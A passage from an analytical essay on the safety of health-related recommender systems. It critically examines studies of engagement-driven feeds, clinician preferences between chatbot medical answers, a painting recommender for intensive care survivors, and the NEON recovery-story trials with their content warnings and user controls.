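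A simplified feed shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose it keeps an estimate, from 0 to 1, of a user's interest in videos about grief. Whenever the user watches one to the end, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards 1. Starting at 0.10, it rises to 0.28, 0.42 and 0.54 after three such videos. If the feed shows grief videos in proportion to the estimate, they grow from a tenth of the feed to more than half of it. The user need not have changed at all. (A real feed would also lower the estimate when the user skipped a video.)

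People with mental illness describe something similar. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, held seven design workshops with 21 social media users who reported having anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants complained that watch time does not distinguish satisfaction from rage, and one described getting sucked in and "reveling in self-hatred". Some hesitated to correct posts that stigmatised mental illness, because a critical comment also counts as engagement and might bring more of the same. They found it easy to start getting recommendations on a topic and hard to stop them. One had blocked the same unwanted source about seven times and still saw its content. These are a small, mostly young group's theories of how feeds work, and the workshops did not measure the feeds.

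The loop can also change the person. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model users whose tastes drift towards whatever they last chose. Their platform recommends only harmless items, but users can ignore these and find harmful ones elsewhere. Let c be the chance that a user picks a recommended item, and h the chance that a user who looks elsewhere ends up with something harmful. The platform maximises

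c − λ(1 − c)h

where λ is the weight it puts on avoiding harm. If tastes are fixed, h is a constant, and the expression always rises with c. The best list is then the one that attracts the most clicks, whatever the value of λ, so the harm penalty changes nothing. If tastes drift, h depends on what the platform recommended earlier, and the penalty begins to matter. In simulations based on real film ratings, recommendation policies that allowed for drift performed up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. The result for fixed tastes does not carry over to a distressing item inside the catalogue, because a penalty could push that item down the list directly.

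### Whether preference shows benefit

Better data and corrections would at most show accurately what people prefer. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that standard accuracy measures treat behaviour as a true record of satisfaction, and that a growing body of work finds this insufficient. In health, satisfaction can also differ from benefit. The NEON evaluation acknowledges that someone could rate a story highly and still find it harmful.

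A sincere preference can also go out of date, as Ginger's sign-up answers can. Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou (2022), in *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, give the example of messages about healthy pregnancy reaching someone who has recently had a miscarriage. They add that people running social media campaigns cannot assess the distress their advertisements cause.

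The largest recent test of whether people prefer safer content used chatbot answers to medical questions, not recommended items. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. In each vote, a clinician chose between two answers without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's vote against the same clinician's scores for both answers.

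| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Scores equal | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other in 46.0% of votes, and that in 19.8% it had no advantage on any safety criterion. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but the figures support a milder conclusion. Most of the 46.0% were ties, some presumably between two safe answers. When clinicians scored one answer as more harmless, they preferred it about 93% of the time, although votes and scores probably agree more because the same person gave both.

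The study's other main finding is that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the votes (51.6%) than harmlessness and accuracy did (48.3%). The researchers call the first three "surface" features, although completeness matters to the substance of a medical answer because omitting a warning can be dangerous. The two sets of features also overlap considerably. The most preferred model received failing harmlessness scores in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, but the models answered different questions, so this comparison is weak evidence.

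It is unclear what this means for paintings or films. Patients lack the clinicians' training, so their preferences might track safety less well. But patients are the best judges of whether a painting upset them, whereas spotting a dangerous drug dose takes expertise. For distress, the more serious fault may be that systems record whether people liked or watched an item, but not how it left them feeling.

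*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. Such a person may spend hours on a platform and get very little out of it. In the model, some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) also models the people who make the content. If all users are alike and the platform ranks by engagement, creators add attention-grabbing tricks until users get no net benefit from watching. Users would then be better off with random recommendations, provided they gain something from content without tricks. With two types of user, either engagement ranking or random recommendations can leave users better off. Both papers prove what could happen under their assumptions, without measuring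 how real feeds affect people.

There is also a good case for learning from behaviour. Someone ashamed of their panic attacks may search for other people's accounts of them long before telling a doctor, and a system that ignored the search would miss a real need. Sad material is also not necessarily bad for sad people. Milton and colleagues' participants did not want their feeds cleared of emotionally heavy posts. They found validation in other people's very specific experiences and in accounts of disability and personal struggle, and one valued heavy content when it matched their emotional state. Some bereaved users in the film example might want to watch the deathbed film.

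The participants designed platforms that let users explain the context of a click or a view, limit their own consumption and tell the feed directly what they wanted. The designs were drawings and craft models, so nobody knows whether people in distress would use such controls, or whether a recommender that learned from that input would show fewer upsetting items.

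## Testing recommendations with clinicians and patients: paintings for intensive care survivors

Ratings and watch time reveal a bad recommendation only after somebody has seen it. To catch problems earlier, a hospital might show the lists to clinicians first and then to a few volunteers. Two studies of the painting recommender, in 2024 and 2025, took this approach. Two engines passed the expert check in the first study, but in the second an expert found war and death in the top 50 paintings of both.

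### The patients and the case for nature pictures

Post-intensive care syndrome includes anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress, and physical and cognitive problems that appear or worsen after a critical illness and last beyond the hospital stay. In their 2025 paper, Yilma and colleagues cite estimates that it affects up to 75% of patients discharged from intensive care. Some hospitals run follow-up clinics or keep diaries that help patients understand what happened while they were sedated, but both take staff time. Art therapists are also scarce, with about 7,000 in the United States and 5,000 in Europe according to the paper, although the European figure comes from a British regulator's factsheet and may cover only the United Kingdom.

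In these studies, "art therapy" means looking at existing paintings, not making new ones. The pictures are meant to hold a patient's attention pleasantly and without causing stress.

Much of the interest in nature scenes goes back to Ulrich, an environmental psychologist who studied how hospital surroundings affect patients. In 1993, Ulrich, Lundén and Eltinge reported how nature pictures and abstract pictures affected people recovering from heart surgery. Yilma and colleagues cite this study in their 2025 paper for the strong reactions to straight-edged abstract art. The 2024 paper cites it for the finding that landscapes with trees and water reduced anxiety and pain more than art without nature did.

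The 1993 report is only one page in a journal supplement, which makes it a weak basis for a rule about hospital art. The story that some abstract pictures had to be taken down immediately may not be about the heart surgery patients, since the 2024 paper attributes it to a 2003 book chapter by Ulrich and Gilpin.

The proposed explanation, that stressed patients project their fears onto ambiguous images, is partly an inference. *Beyond the dichotomy of figurative and abstract art in hospitals* describes it as a conclusion drawn from studies in which patients felt vulnerable, stressed and uneasy. If the explanation is right, expert review is limited because a healthy reviewer may not see what a frightened patient would in the same picture.

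### Four experts check four engines

For the 2024 study, Yilma and colleagues added the nature paintings from their earlier survey to the 2,368 from the National Gallery. ResNet-50, BLIP and the two text engines (BERT and the topic model) ranked the combined collection for each of the three starting paintings.

Before any patient saw the results, four experts looked at each engine's top three pictures for each starting painting. Three specialised in affective design (design for emotional effect), and the fourth was an intensive care nurse. They did not know which engine each picture came from. The researchers wanted to know whether the engines were suitable for use without human intervention.

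Each expert scored each engine from 1 to 5 for each starting painting. Each engine received 12 scores, so its total could range from 12 to 60.

| Engine | Painting 1 (out of 20) | Painting 2 (out of 20) | Painting 3 (out of 20) | Total (out of 60) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 33 | 2.75 |
| BLIP | 8 | 11 | 8 | 27 | 2.25 |
| BERT | 6 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 1.83 |
| Topic model | 5 | 10 | 4 | 19 | 1.58 |

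These scores measure how well the experts thought each recommendation matched the original "in terms of the overall experience they evoke", whether visually or in meaning. Likeness is a fair proxy for safety, since a picture that feels like a calm landscape is unlikely to frighten anyone. But a low score could mean that a picture was dull, cheerful in the wrong way or horrifying. Even the best engine averaged less than 3, the middle of the scale.

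The ranking in the totals reverses for Painting 2, where ResNet came last, behind both text engines. If the paper numbers the paintings consistently, patients are also most likely to pick Painting 2, because it got 63 votes in the earlier survey and the other two got 32 each. The ranking also depends on the expert. The nurse, the only clinician on the panel, gave BLIP and BERT seven points each.

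The researchers dropped both text engines because of the experts' written comments, not because of a cut-off score. The experts found these engines' pictures dark and likely to evoke negative emotions, and some contained violence that could trigger traumatic memories. The decision was sensible, but BERT's total was only five points below BLIP's, so a team that had collected only scores might have kept an engine that recommended violent pictures.

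Most of the people who chose the starting paintings had not been hospital patients. *When Darkness Brings Light* (Kim, van Rompay and colleagues, 2026) describes what must be the same survey, since it also had 186 participants and its top three pictures got the same numbers of votes. Nine participants had been in intensive care, and 132 had been ill without going to hospital.

### The 2024 trial with 150 volunteers

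Yilma and colleagues then recruited 150 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and split them into three groups of 50. One group saw pictures chosen by an expert, another saw ResNet's recommendations and the third saw BLIP's. Each participant picked one of the three starting paintings and saw three recommended pictures. They imagined entering the scene and wrote three or four sentences about how it felt. They reported their mood and rated ten emotions before and after the session, which typically took 23 minutes.

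At the start, 44.6% of the volunteers were in a negative mood. Afterwards, 13.6% were in a negative mood, 70.5% in a positive one and 15.8% in a neutral one. The groups did not differ significantly in their emotions or how they rated the pictures. Yilma and colleagues nevertheless write that people saw the engines' pictures as better for healing than the expert's, which goes beyond these results.

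The researchers used a language model to classify the volunteers' sentences as positive or negative. It labelled 4% of sentences negative in the expert group, 2% in the ResNet group and none in the BLIP group. The BLIP figure can't be right, because the paper quotes a volunteer in that group who wrote that an image "brings pessimistic thoughts". A volunteer in the expert group wrote of feeling lost, with "nowhere to hide".

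Percentages of sentences are also a poor measure of harm to people. If everyone in a group of 50 wrote three or four sentences about each of three pictures, the group produced 450 to 600 sentences, and 4% of those is about 20. Those 20 sentences could have come from five unhappy people or from 20.

Each engine could show its volunteers at most nine different pictures, three for each of the three starting paintings, and the experts had presumably already inspected them all. The trial therefore shows little about pictures further down the lists. Those pictures matter because, as Yilma and colleagues argue, a lasting effect would require a continuous supply of new art. A patient who looked at three new pictures a day would reach the fiftieth on day 17.

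### One expert and two shortlists

In the 2025 study, the researchers used ResNet and BLIP to assist an expert, who would approve every picture. After looking through the whole collection, the expert chose three pictures to go with each starting painting, once from the full collection and once from each engine's 200 top-ranked works.

The expert took 37.5 minutes to choose from the full collection for all three starting paintings, compared with about 15 minutes using ResNet's shortlists and about 17 using BLIP's. The expert found the full collection tiring to sift through and thought the shortlists had brought up a few relevant works that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

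The time saving is plausible but uncertain, because it is based on one person and three timings per method, and the timings leave out the initial look through the collection. If the expert used the methods in the order the paper lists them, practice would also have made the shortlists seem faster. The expert spent 12.5 minutes on the full collection of about 2,300 works, or a third of a second per picture, and so cannot have looked carefully at every one. With a shortlist of 200, the expert had about a second and a half per picture.

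The engines also save little time in this system, 20 to 22 minutes in total, because it has only three starting paintings and the expert's selections can serve every patient. They would save much more if each patient had an individual profile or needed new pictures every week.

More importantly, the expert found distressing content in the top 50 from both engines, along with irrelevant works such as dark interiors. Yilma and colleagues quote the expert's remarks but don't say how many pictures were distressing, so there might have been two or 20 in each 50. Both engines had passed the check in 2024, but the experts were not necessarily wrong then, since they had judged only the top three.

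The researchers then showed the expert's selections to another 150 volunteers, again in three groups of 50. Negative moods fell from 47.1% to 17.1%, and 72.6% of volunteers ended in a positive mood. The groups did not differ significantly. However, the paper gives the sample for this test as 38 people instead of 150.

Some negative reactions remained. The language model labelled 4% of sentences negative in the group whose pictures came from the full collection, 4% with ResNet's shortlists and 2% with BLIP's. Yilma and colleagues blame bad memories and pictures that were too stimulating or not stimulating enough. Both engines' percentages are two points higher than in 2024, when nobody had reviewed their recommendations one by one. The volunteers and pictures were different and the numbers are small, so this comparison does not show that review made things worse, but it also gives no evidence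 that review helped.

### What the two trials can establish

Both papers describe the volunteers as post-intensive care patients, but only 44 of the 150 in the first study had been in intensive care, and 69 in the second. To qualify, people had to have received hospital treatment after a COVID-19 diagnosis. Most reported anxiety or depression, so they were not a random sample of healthy adults. They were, however, well enough to do paid online tasks regularly and had a perfect approval record on the site. The patients most likely to react badly to a picture may be the least likely to meet those conditions. (The second paper's figures for length of stay add up to 248 people, which suggests that some volunteers chose more than one answer.)

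Neither study had an untreated control group. People may feel better after 20 quiet minutes of imagining and writing, whatever they look at, and paid volunteers in a "guided art therapy" session may guess what answer the researchers hope for. Mood improved similarly with hand-picked pictures, unedited recommendations and reviewed shortlists, so the session may have mattered more than the choice of pictures. To test whether personalisation matters, the researchers would have needed another group that saw pleasant nature paintings chosen without regard to preference.

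The papers also report only how many people were in each kind of mood before and after. These totals can improve even when some people get worse, and a safety test is meant to find those people. For example, if 45 volunteers cheer up and five become upset, the number in a negative mood still falls by 40.

Above all, neither study allows a fair comparison between reviewed and unreviewed lists. In 2024 volunteers saw the engines' top three paintings without any review, while in 2025 an expert had selected all the paintings. Yilma and colleagues conclude that collaboration between an expert and the software improves therapeutic outcomes, but their 2025 trial compared three versions of expert selection and found no significant difference in mood between them. This does not prove that the versions are equivalent, because groups of 50 are too small to detect anything but large differences.

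Both papers report the same effect sizes for two emotions, although they studied different volunteers, so these results need checking before anyone uses them.

| Emotion and groups compared | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| "Afraid": expert and ResNet | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| "Afraid": expert and BLIP | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| "Scared": expert and ResNet | 0.122 | 0.122 |

Two separate groups of 150 people are very unlikely to produce three values that match to three decimal places. The sentences around the figures are also almost the same, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers reused text from the first paper and forgot to update it. The journal version still contains these values, although the journal has since made minor corrections to the article. Until the researchers explain the match, the emotion results in the 2025 paper are best left out of any argument about safety.

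This is unfortunate because fear is the closest thing to harm that either study measured. In the 2024 study, the largest differences between groups were on these two emotions, though none was statistically significant. The median change in "afraid" was zero for people who saw ResNet's pictures. That could mean the pictures did not calm them, or that most of them were not afraid to begin with.

### How much harm a small trial can miss

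Suppose that the language model had been right about the BLIP group in 2024 and that none of the 50 volunteers had a bad reaction. It would be tempting to call the pictures safe. But if each patient has a probability p of reacting badly, the chance of seeing no bad reactions among 50 people is (1 − p)^50. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

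(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

If nobody in a trial of 50 people reacts badly, the true rate of bad reactions could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people in the trial. In a hospital that offered the pictures to 1,000 patients a year, that rate would mean almost 60 people reacting badly. If the true rate were 2%, there would be a 36% chance of no bad reactions in a trial of this size.

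| People tested, none with a bad reaction | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is there because the volunteers did not all see the same pictures. If a group of 50 split evenly between the three starting paintings, only about 17 people saw any given recommendation. Even if nobody in the group was upset, a single picture could still upset one viewer in seven.

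All these figures are valid only if the people tested resemble the patients who will use the service. If the volunteers are more resilient than the patients, the true rate could be higher than the one in the table.

Comparing two groups takes even more people. Suppose that 10% of patients react badly to unreviewed lists and 4% to reviewed ones. Researchers would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 in each, they could expect five bad reactions to the unreviewed lists and two to the reviewed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

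### How to run a better test

Much of the testing can happen before any patient is involved. Reviewers should check every picture a patient could reach in each list, which means the top 50 or more if the service is to run for weeks. They should judge separately whether each picture suits the patient's choice and whether it could distress someone recovering from intensive care. One reviewer's objection should be enough to hold a picture back for discussion, because a serious warning can be lost when it is averaged with three favourable scores. Some reviewers should be survivors of intensive care, who may notice things that designers and nurses miss.

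Researchers can also test the reviewers by slipping in pictures that a separate panel has already judged unsuitable and counting how many get through. A small miss rate matters when lists are long. If a reviewer overlooks one unsuitable picture in ten and a list contains five unsuitable ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would lower this to about 5%, but only if the two make their mistakes independently, which people with the same training probably don't.

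This stage would also supply the count missing from the 2025 paper. For example, if reviewers find six unsuitable pictures in an engine's top 50 and let one through, the researchers learn that review removed five, without showing those five to any patient.

The trial should recruit people who have been in intensive care, ideally through follow-up clinics where staff know them and can help if a session goes badly. Researchers could randomly assign them to reviewed personal recommendations, reviewed nature pictures that are the same for everyone, or a quiet writing task without pictures. Comparing these groups would separate the effect of personalisation from the effects of looking at art and of sitting down for 20 minutes.

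Before starting, the team should define what counts as a bad reaction and how many would stop the trial. Participants should report after each picture whether it upset them, so that the team can tell which picture caused a reaction. The results should include the number of people who got worse. If someone leaves partway through, the team should record a possible bad reaction until it learns otherwise. Calling participants a few days later could reveal whether memories returned after the session.

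It would be hard to justify giving one group of patients completely unreviewed lists, now that an expert has found scenes of injury and death in them. In a more acceptable design, researchers would first remove the obviously unsuitable works from the whole catalogue, which is feasible for a collection of this size. Half the patients would then get the software's recommendations directly, and the other half would get recommendations that a clinician had checked for each patient. This would show whether individual review adds anything once the obviously unsuitable works are gone, which a hospital needs to know before committing staff to it.

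### The case for and against clinician review

Review is valuable mainly because it caught problems the software could not detect. An expert can see without labelled data that a battle scene is a poor choice for someone who nearly died. A clinician who knows the patient can take account of what happened in hospital, and one who is present during the session can respond if a picture causes distress. In the 2025 study, the engines cut more than 2,000 works to a manageable number, and the expert then removed the unsuitable ones.

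Review is tiring, however. The expert in the 2025 study complained of this after a single round of selections from the full collection. Shortlists reduce the work, but a clinician who has approved 40 harmless ones in a row may stop looking closely, particularly if the software's choices are usually good. Neither painting study tested for such over-reliance, and an experiment with one expert was unlikely to reveal it. Planting unsuitable pictures in the shortlists would be a good way to detect it in routine use, provided that the system removes them before the patient's session.

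Reviewers also disagree. In the 2024 pilot, the four experts gave the topic model's pictures for Painting 2 scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3. They were judging similarity and might agree more about danger, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for danger. If a hospital employs only one reviewer, its patients depend on that person's judgement.

Too much caution can also exclude useful paintings. Kim and colleagues deliberately used dark paintings in the survey that produced the starting pictures. Participants first recalled an illness and chose one of six bleak nature scenes to express how it had felt. They then chose a hopeful painting and imagined recovering in it. The most popular bleak scene was a snowstorm, chosen by 47 people. A reviewer told to remove violent storms would probably have rejected it.

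After recalling their illness, 107 of the 186 participants were in a negative mood. At the end none were, and 178 were in a positive mood. This is weak evidence that dark paintings help patients, because the study had no control group and most participants were healthy people remembering a past illness. Kim and colleagues stress that the negative pictures need a careful structure, with positive ones afterwards. The participants also knew they were choosing a picture to represent a bad time, whereas a patient who asks for a calm landscape and is shown a painting of a storm is unprepared. Reviewers could therefore exclude dark works from automatic recommendations but keep them available for therapists to use on purpose.

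Private associations are the hardest problem for reviewers. They can recognise that a deathbed scene might upset patients, but they can't know that a painting of a lake will remind one patient of where his brother drowned. Asking viewers to imagine stepping into the scene may make such memories more likely to surface. In the 2025 study, one volunteer imagined reading by a lake and enjoyed hearing other people's conversations, but also felt a little anxious because those people were there. Reviewers could not have predicted that reaction from the picture, however carefully they examined it.

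One way to reduce the problem is to learn more about the patient first. In *Affect-aware Cross-Domain Recommendation for Art Therapy via Music Preference Elicitation*, Yilma and Leiva (2025) asked people about music and used their answers to recommend paintings. In a study with 200 users, this worked better than the usual method of asking about pictures. Musical preferences may reveal more about a person's emotional state than choices between pictures do, but they will not reveal a specific traumatic event, such as a drowning.

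Yilma and colleagues suggest asking patients about personal trauma before therapy begins. This would identify some triggers, and a clinician could then remove every painting of a lake from that patient's list. But the question itself may be distressing, some patients will not want to answer it on a form, and others will not know that a scene affects them until they see it. For this last group, the only reliable warning is their own reaction, so someone has to notice it and the patient has to be able to stop.

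## Content warnings, patient controls and harm monitoring: recovery stories in the NEON trials

Someone using a website alone at home has no therapist in the room to notice when a picture upsets them. Narrative Experiences Online (NEON), a research programme led from the University of Nottingham, built a website for this kind of use. It offered first-person accounts of recovery from mental health problems, as prose, poetry, audio, video or pictures, and a recommender called NarraGive matched them to users. The collection grew from 348 stories when the trials opened in March 2020 to 659 when they ended.

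One trial, also called NEON, enrolled 739 people who had experienced psychosis in the previous five years. The other, NEON-O, enrolled 1,023 people with other mental health problems. The team labelled the stories and gave users ways to avoid or leave them, rather than having clinicians approve stories for each user.

### How recovery stories can harm

Before building the website, the team studied the risks by interviewing 77 people in England who had experienced mental health problems (Rennick-Egglestone, Ramsay and colleagues, 2019, *The impact of mental health recovery narratives on recipients*). Some said other people's recovery stories had made them feel less alone or more hopeful, but the interviewees also described four kinds of harm.

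Some people felt inadequate because the narrator had recovered so much better than they had. Others felt disconnected from the narrator, sometimes because the narrator's troubles seemed minor compared with their own. One man could not see why a woman was talking about the loss of her pet. Some became pessimistic about how much recovery was possible. The fourth harm was emotional burden. One woman felt low for days after hearing other people's stories.

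A narrator's achievements gave some interviewees hope but left others feeling inadequate and discouraged, so choosing only cheerful stories would not have made the website safe. Timing also mattered. A woman who heard explicit accounts while she was in hospital found herself experiencing the narrators' emotions.

The interviews show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. They also mix recorded stories with stories told face to face. Interviewees more often felt burdened by accounts of pure distress, which NEON did not accept because every story in its collection had to include some strength, success or survival.

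Imitation is a further risk. The trial protocol, *Impact of receiving recorded mental health recovery narratives on quality of life*, cites a review which found that some people with eating disorders copied behaviour that narrators described. Details such as daily calorie counts made this more likely. NEON therefore rejected stories that described harmful behaviour in enough detail to encourage imitation.

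The team also tested whether some stories help everyone. Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2021), in *Recorded Mental Health Recovery Narratives as a Resource for People*, showed 40 users of mental health services a random selection from 30 stories. After each story, participants rated its effect on their hope from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. The average was 5.3, and 28 of the 30 stories raised hope in some people and lowered it in others. The other two raised hope in everyone who saw them. However, the study collected only 281 ratings, or about nine per story. Even if none of nine people reacts badly to a story, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 28%.

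### Consent and human labels

The first safeguard was informed consent. Before joining, people read that the stories might leave them feeling disconnected, pessimistic, burdened or inadequate, or might lead them to copy harmful behaviour. When 25 people tried a prototype, some found this emphasis on harm off-putting. The advice that strong emotional responses are normal made the stories sound frightening. Consent also covers the whole service, so it can't help a user decide whether to open a particular story.

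For that, the team needed a description of every story. *INCRESE* (Llewellyn-Beardsley, Barbic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Inventory of Characteristics of Recovery Stories, a 77-item form covering a story's eligibility and format, its narrator, its shape and tone, and its content. To test an earlier version, four people each coded the same 95 stories twice, two weeks apart.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

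kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for labels that apply to few stories. If coders agree on 90% of stories but would have agreed on 80% by chance, kappa is only 0.5. In the test, kappa ranged across items from 0.58, which the researchers class as moderate, to a perfect 1.00.

Five of the characteristics trigger a content warning:

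- sexual violence and other abuse
- death or danger to someone's life
- self-harm, which covers eating disorders
- aggressive or violent behaviour
- prejudice, discrimination and other injustice

Coders found the original names of these labels stark and potentially distressing in themselves. The project's advisers with experience of mental health problems independently agreed, so the team changed the names.

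For the trials, one researcher coded each story in full and another checked only the warnings. If either thought a warning applied, the story carried it. Suppose each rater misses 20% of the stories that need a warning. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if each also wrongly labels 10% of the other stories, 19% of those will carry a needless warning. A needless warning is a small nuisance to a user who can click past it, but a user who has blocked the category won't see a story that might have helped.

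A more basic problem is that the warnings do not cover most of the harms described in the interviews. They flag topics such as violence and death, but readers feel inadequate or disconnected when they compare themselves with the narrator. A story by someone who recovered quickly and published a book might need no warning, yet could make a reader who has been ill for 20 years feel worse. A label based only on the story could not predict this, because the effect depends on the reader.

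### Whether content warnings reduce distress

Before opening a labelled story, users saw its warnings and had to choose whether to continue. The team adopted warnings because clinicians customarily give them and because of the ethical principle of avoiding harm, not because it had good evidence that they work. In the prototype study, 15 of the 25 participants thought the warnings were a good idea. One wanted a warning on every story, and two said the categories did not cover eating disorders well enough. The team then added eating disorders to the name of the self-harm warning.

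The team searched three databases for the protocol, published in July 2020, and found only four publications with evidence on warnings in real use, none of them about recovery stories. In some of this research, warnings reduced stress among students with post-traumatic stress disorder and made negative emotions less intense. They could also increase avoidance, which may stop people from learning to cope with distressing material.

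The only randomised trial among the four was less encouraging. After reading disturbing literary passages, people who believed that words can cause harm reported slightly more anxiety if they had received a warning. Warnings also slightly increased people's estimates of the risk of lasting emotional harm after a trauma. The increase in anxiety is a concern for a mental health service, whose users may be especially likely to think that a story could hurt them.

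These results mainly concern whether a warning prepares someone for what they are about to read. A warning can also help by letting a person skip the story, even if it has no calming effect. The NEON trials can't show whether warnings help in either way because everyone who had access to the stories also got the warnings.

### Blocking a story and getting help

Users could block any of the five warning categories before seeing their first story, and the website then hid every story with that label. They could also block formats, such as audio, as long as they left at least one available. If a story upset them, they could block it partway through. Users could unblock stories later, but the protocol specified that the website would show only the number of blocked stories, because even the titles might be distressing.

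Every page had an "I'm upset" button, which opened a page with helplines, self-help exercises, details of health services and a reminder of what the user had earlier written down as helpful when upset. After the prototype study, the team added online peer support for people who did not want to contact a formal service. Another button, "Get me out of here", took the user straight to a neutral web page. Fifteen of the 25 prototype users liked having this button, though eight thought its name was too dramatic.

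These controls are sensible and easy to provide, and they are useful when a story has private associations for a user that no reviewer could foresee. But they require the user to recognise distress and act on it. The team excluded people in crisis from the experiment with 30 stories and from the prototype study, but not from the trials. Eighteen people in the NEON trial were psychiatric inpatients when they joined. It is not known how well someone in that position can use a blocking menu.

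Besides using NarraGive's recommendations, users could ask for a random story, browse by category or return to stories they had saved or found hopeful. The website chose everyone's first story from a small pool of stories that had no content warnings and consistently good hope ratings. These routes reduce exposure bias, since people can find and rate stories that the recommender would not have shown them. NarraGive supplied 44% of the stories requested in NEON and 37% in NEON-O. Blocks also applied to the other routes, which is a good reason to build such controls into the website rather than the recommender.

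### How NarraGive chose a story

After each story, users were asked, "How hopeful did the story leave you feeling?", on a scale from −1 ("less hopeful than before") through 0 ("no change") to 2 ("much more hopeful"). Four optional questions asked how similar the narrator was to the user, how similar their lives were, how much the user had learned, and how emotionally connected the user felt. NarraGive used the hope rating and the two similarity ratings, and gave hope twice the weight of each similarity rating.

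It ran three algorithms. The content-based one looked for stories whose INCRESE characteristics resembled those of stories the user had rated highly. The two collaborative ones were SVD, a form of matrix factorisation, and SVD++, an extension that also considers which items a person has rated, whatever the rating. Each algorithm listed the ten stories with the highest predicted ratings, leaving out any that the user had seen or blocked. The website then showed the one story with the highest prediction among these 30 candidates. (The protocol had planned to offer users a short list.)

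Even with double weight, hope may not decide which story scores higher if the software adds up the weighted answers. A story that leaves a user less hopeful could still score 3 on each similarity question because the narrator and the narrator's life closely resemble the user and their life. It could then outscore a story that leaves the user a bit more hopeful but has nothing in common with them.

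Similar but discouraging: 2 × (−1) + 3 + 3 = 4

Different but encouraging: 2 × 1 + 0 + 0 = 2

The discouraging story gets the higher score, so NarraGive would look for similar stories. This could happen when someone reads about a person with the same diagnosis who never got back to work. It was probably uncommon, because users answered the optional questions in only 24% of ratings in NEON and 28% in NEON-O. A designer could prevent it by not counting similarity in a story's favour when the reader reports feeling less hopeful.

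### How well NarraGive performed

After the trials closed, *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives* tested the three algorithms on participants' ratings. NEON had 2,288 ratings from 284 people, and NEON-O had 1,896 from 409 people. Rated stories had a median of three ratings in NEON and two in NEON-O. The table gives the results for hope, with a range where the two collaborative algorithms differed.

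| Measure | Better result | NEON, content-based | NEON, collaborative | NEON-O, content-based | NEON-O, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Lower | 0.686 | 0.646–0.650 | 0.685 | 0.644–0.650 |
| Precision | Higher | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.181 | 0.180 |
| Similarity of stories within a list | Lower | 0.542 | 0.530–0.531 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Coverage | Higher | 81.6% | 70.9–71.6% | 89.1% | 84.8–85.0% |
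| Unfairness by gender | Lower | 0.429 | 0.371–0.375 | 0.387 | 0.317–0.327 |
| Unfairness by ethnicity | Lower | 0.395 | 0.338–0.345 | 0.399 | 0.343–0.345 |

Average error is the mean gap between the predicted and actual ratings, so the algorithms were typically wrong by about two thirds of a step. The collaborative ones were slightly more accurate in both trials. The published totals for each answer also allow a comparison with a program that always makes the same prediction. In NEON-O, always predicting "no change" would have given an average error of 0.66, which is lower than the content-based algorithm's and nearly as low as the collaborative ones'. In NEON, always predicting "a bit more hopeful" would have given 0.72, so the algorithms did slightly better than that. This comparison slightly disadvantages the collaborative algorithms, which try to minimise squared errors rather than absolute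 ones. A typical story had only two or three ratings, so much better predictions would have been surprising.

Diversity, measured by the average cosine similarity between the stories on a list, hardly differed between the algorithms. The researchers suspect that comparing so many characteristics makes all pairs of stories appear about equally similar.

Coverage is the share of stories that appeared among the top ten for at least one participant. The percentages look high because they leave out stories without ratings, which the algorithms could not recommend. In each trial, more than 280 stories had no ratings. When those are included, even the content-based algorithm could recommend only about half the collection. Three other stories had between one and three ratings, all fairly low, and never appeared on anyone's list. Leaving them out might have protected users from bad stories, or one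 or two people's reactions might have hidden stories that would have helped others.

The unfairness measure is the closest to a safety test. It measures whether the algorithm overestimates ratings more for one group than for another, which the researchers considered important because a story may do harm if it turns out worse than predicted. They compared women and people of other genders with men, and all other ethnic groups with White British participants. The collaborative algorithms did better on both comparisons. However, an average difference per story is very noisy when most stories have so few ratings. The groups are also demographic, so the results don't show whether predictions were worse for people in crisis.

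### What the metrics miss

Precision is the share of recommended stories that count as relevant. For hope, the researchers counted a story as relevant if it increased hope or left it unchanged, because they wanted to separate harmless stories from those that reduced hope. That is reasonable for a safety check but generous for a service meant to help. Under this definition, 91% of all hope ratings in NEON and 89% in NEON-O were for relevant stories. If only increased hope had counted, the figures would have been 52% and 45%.

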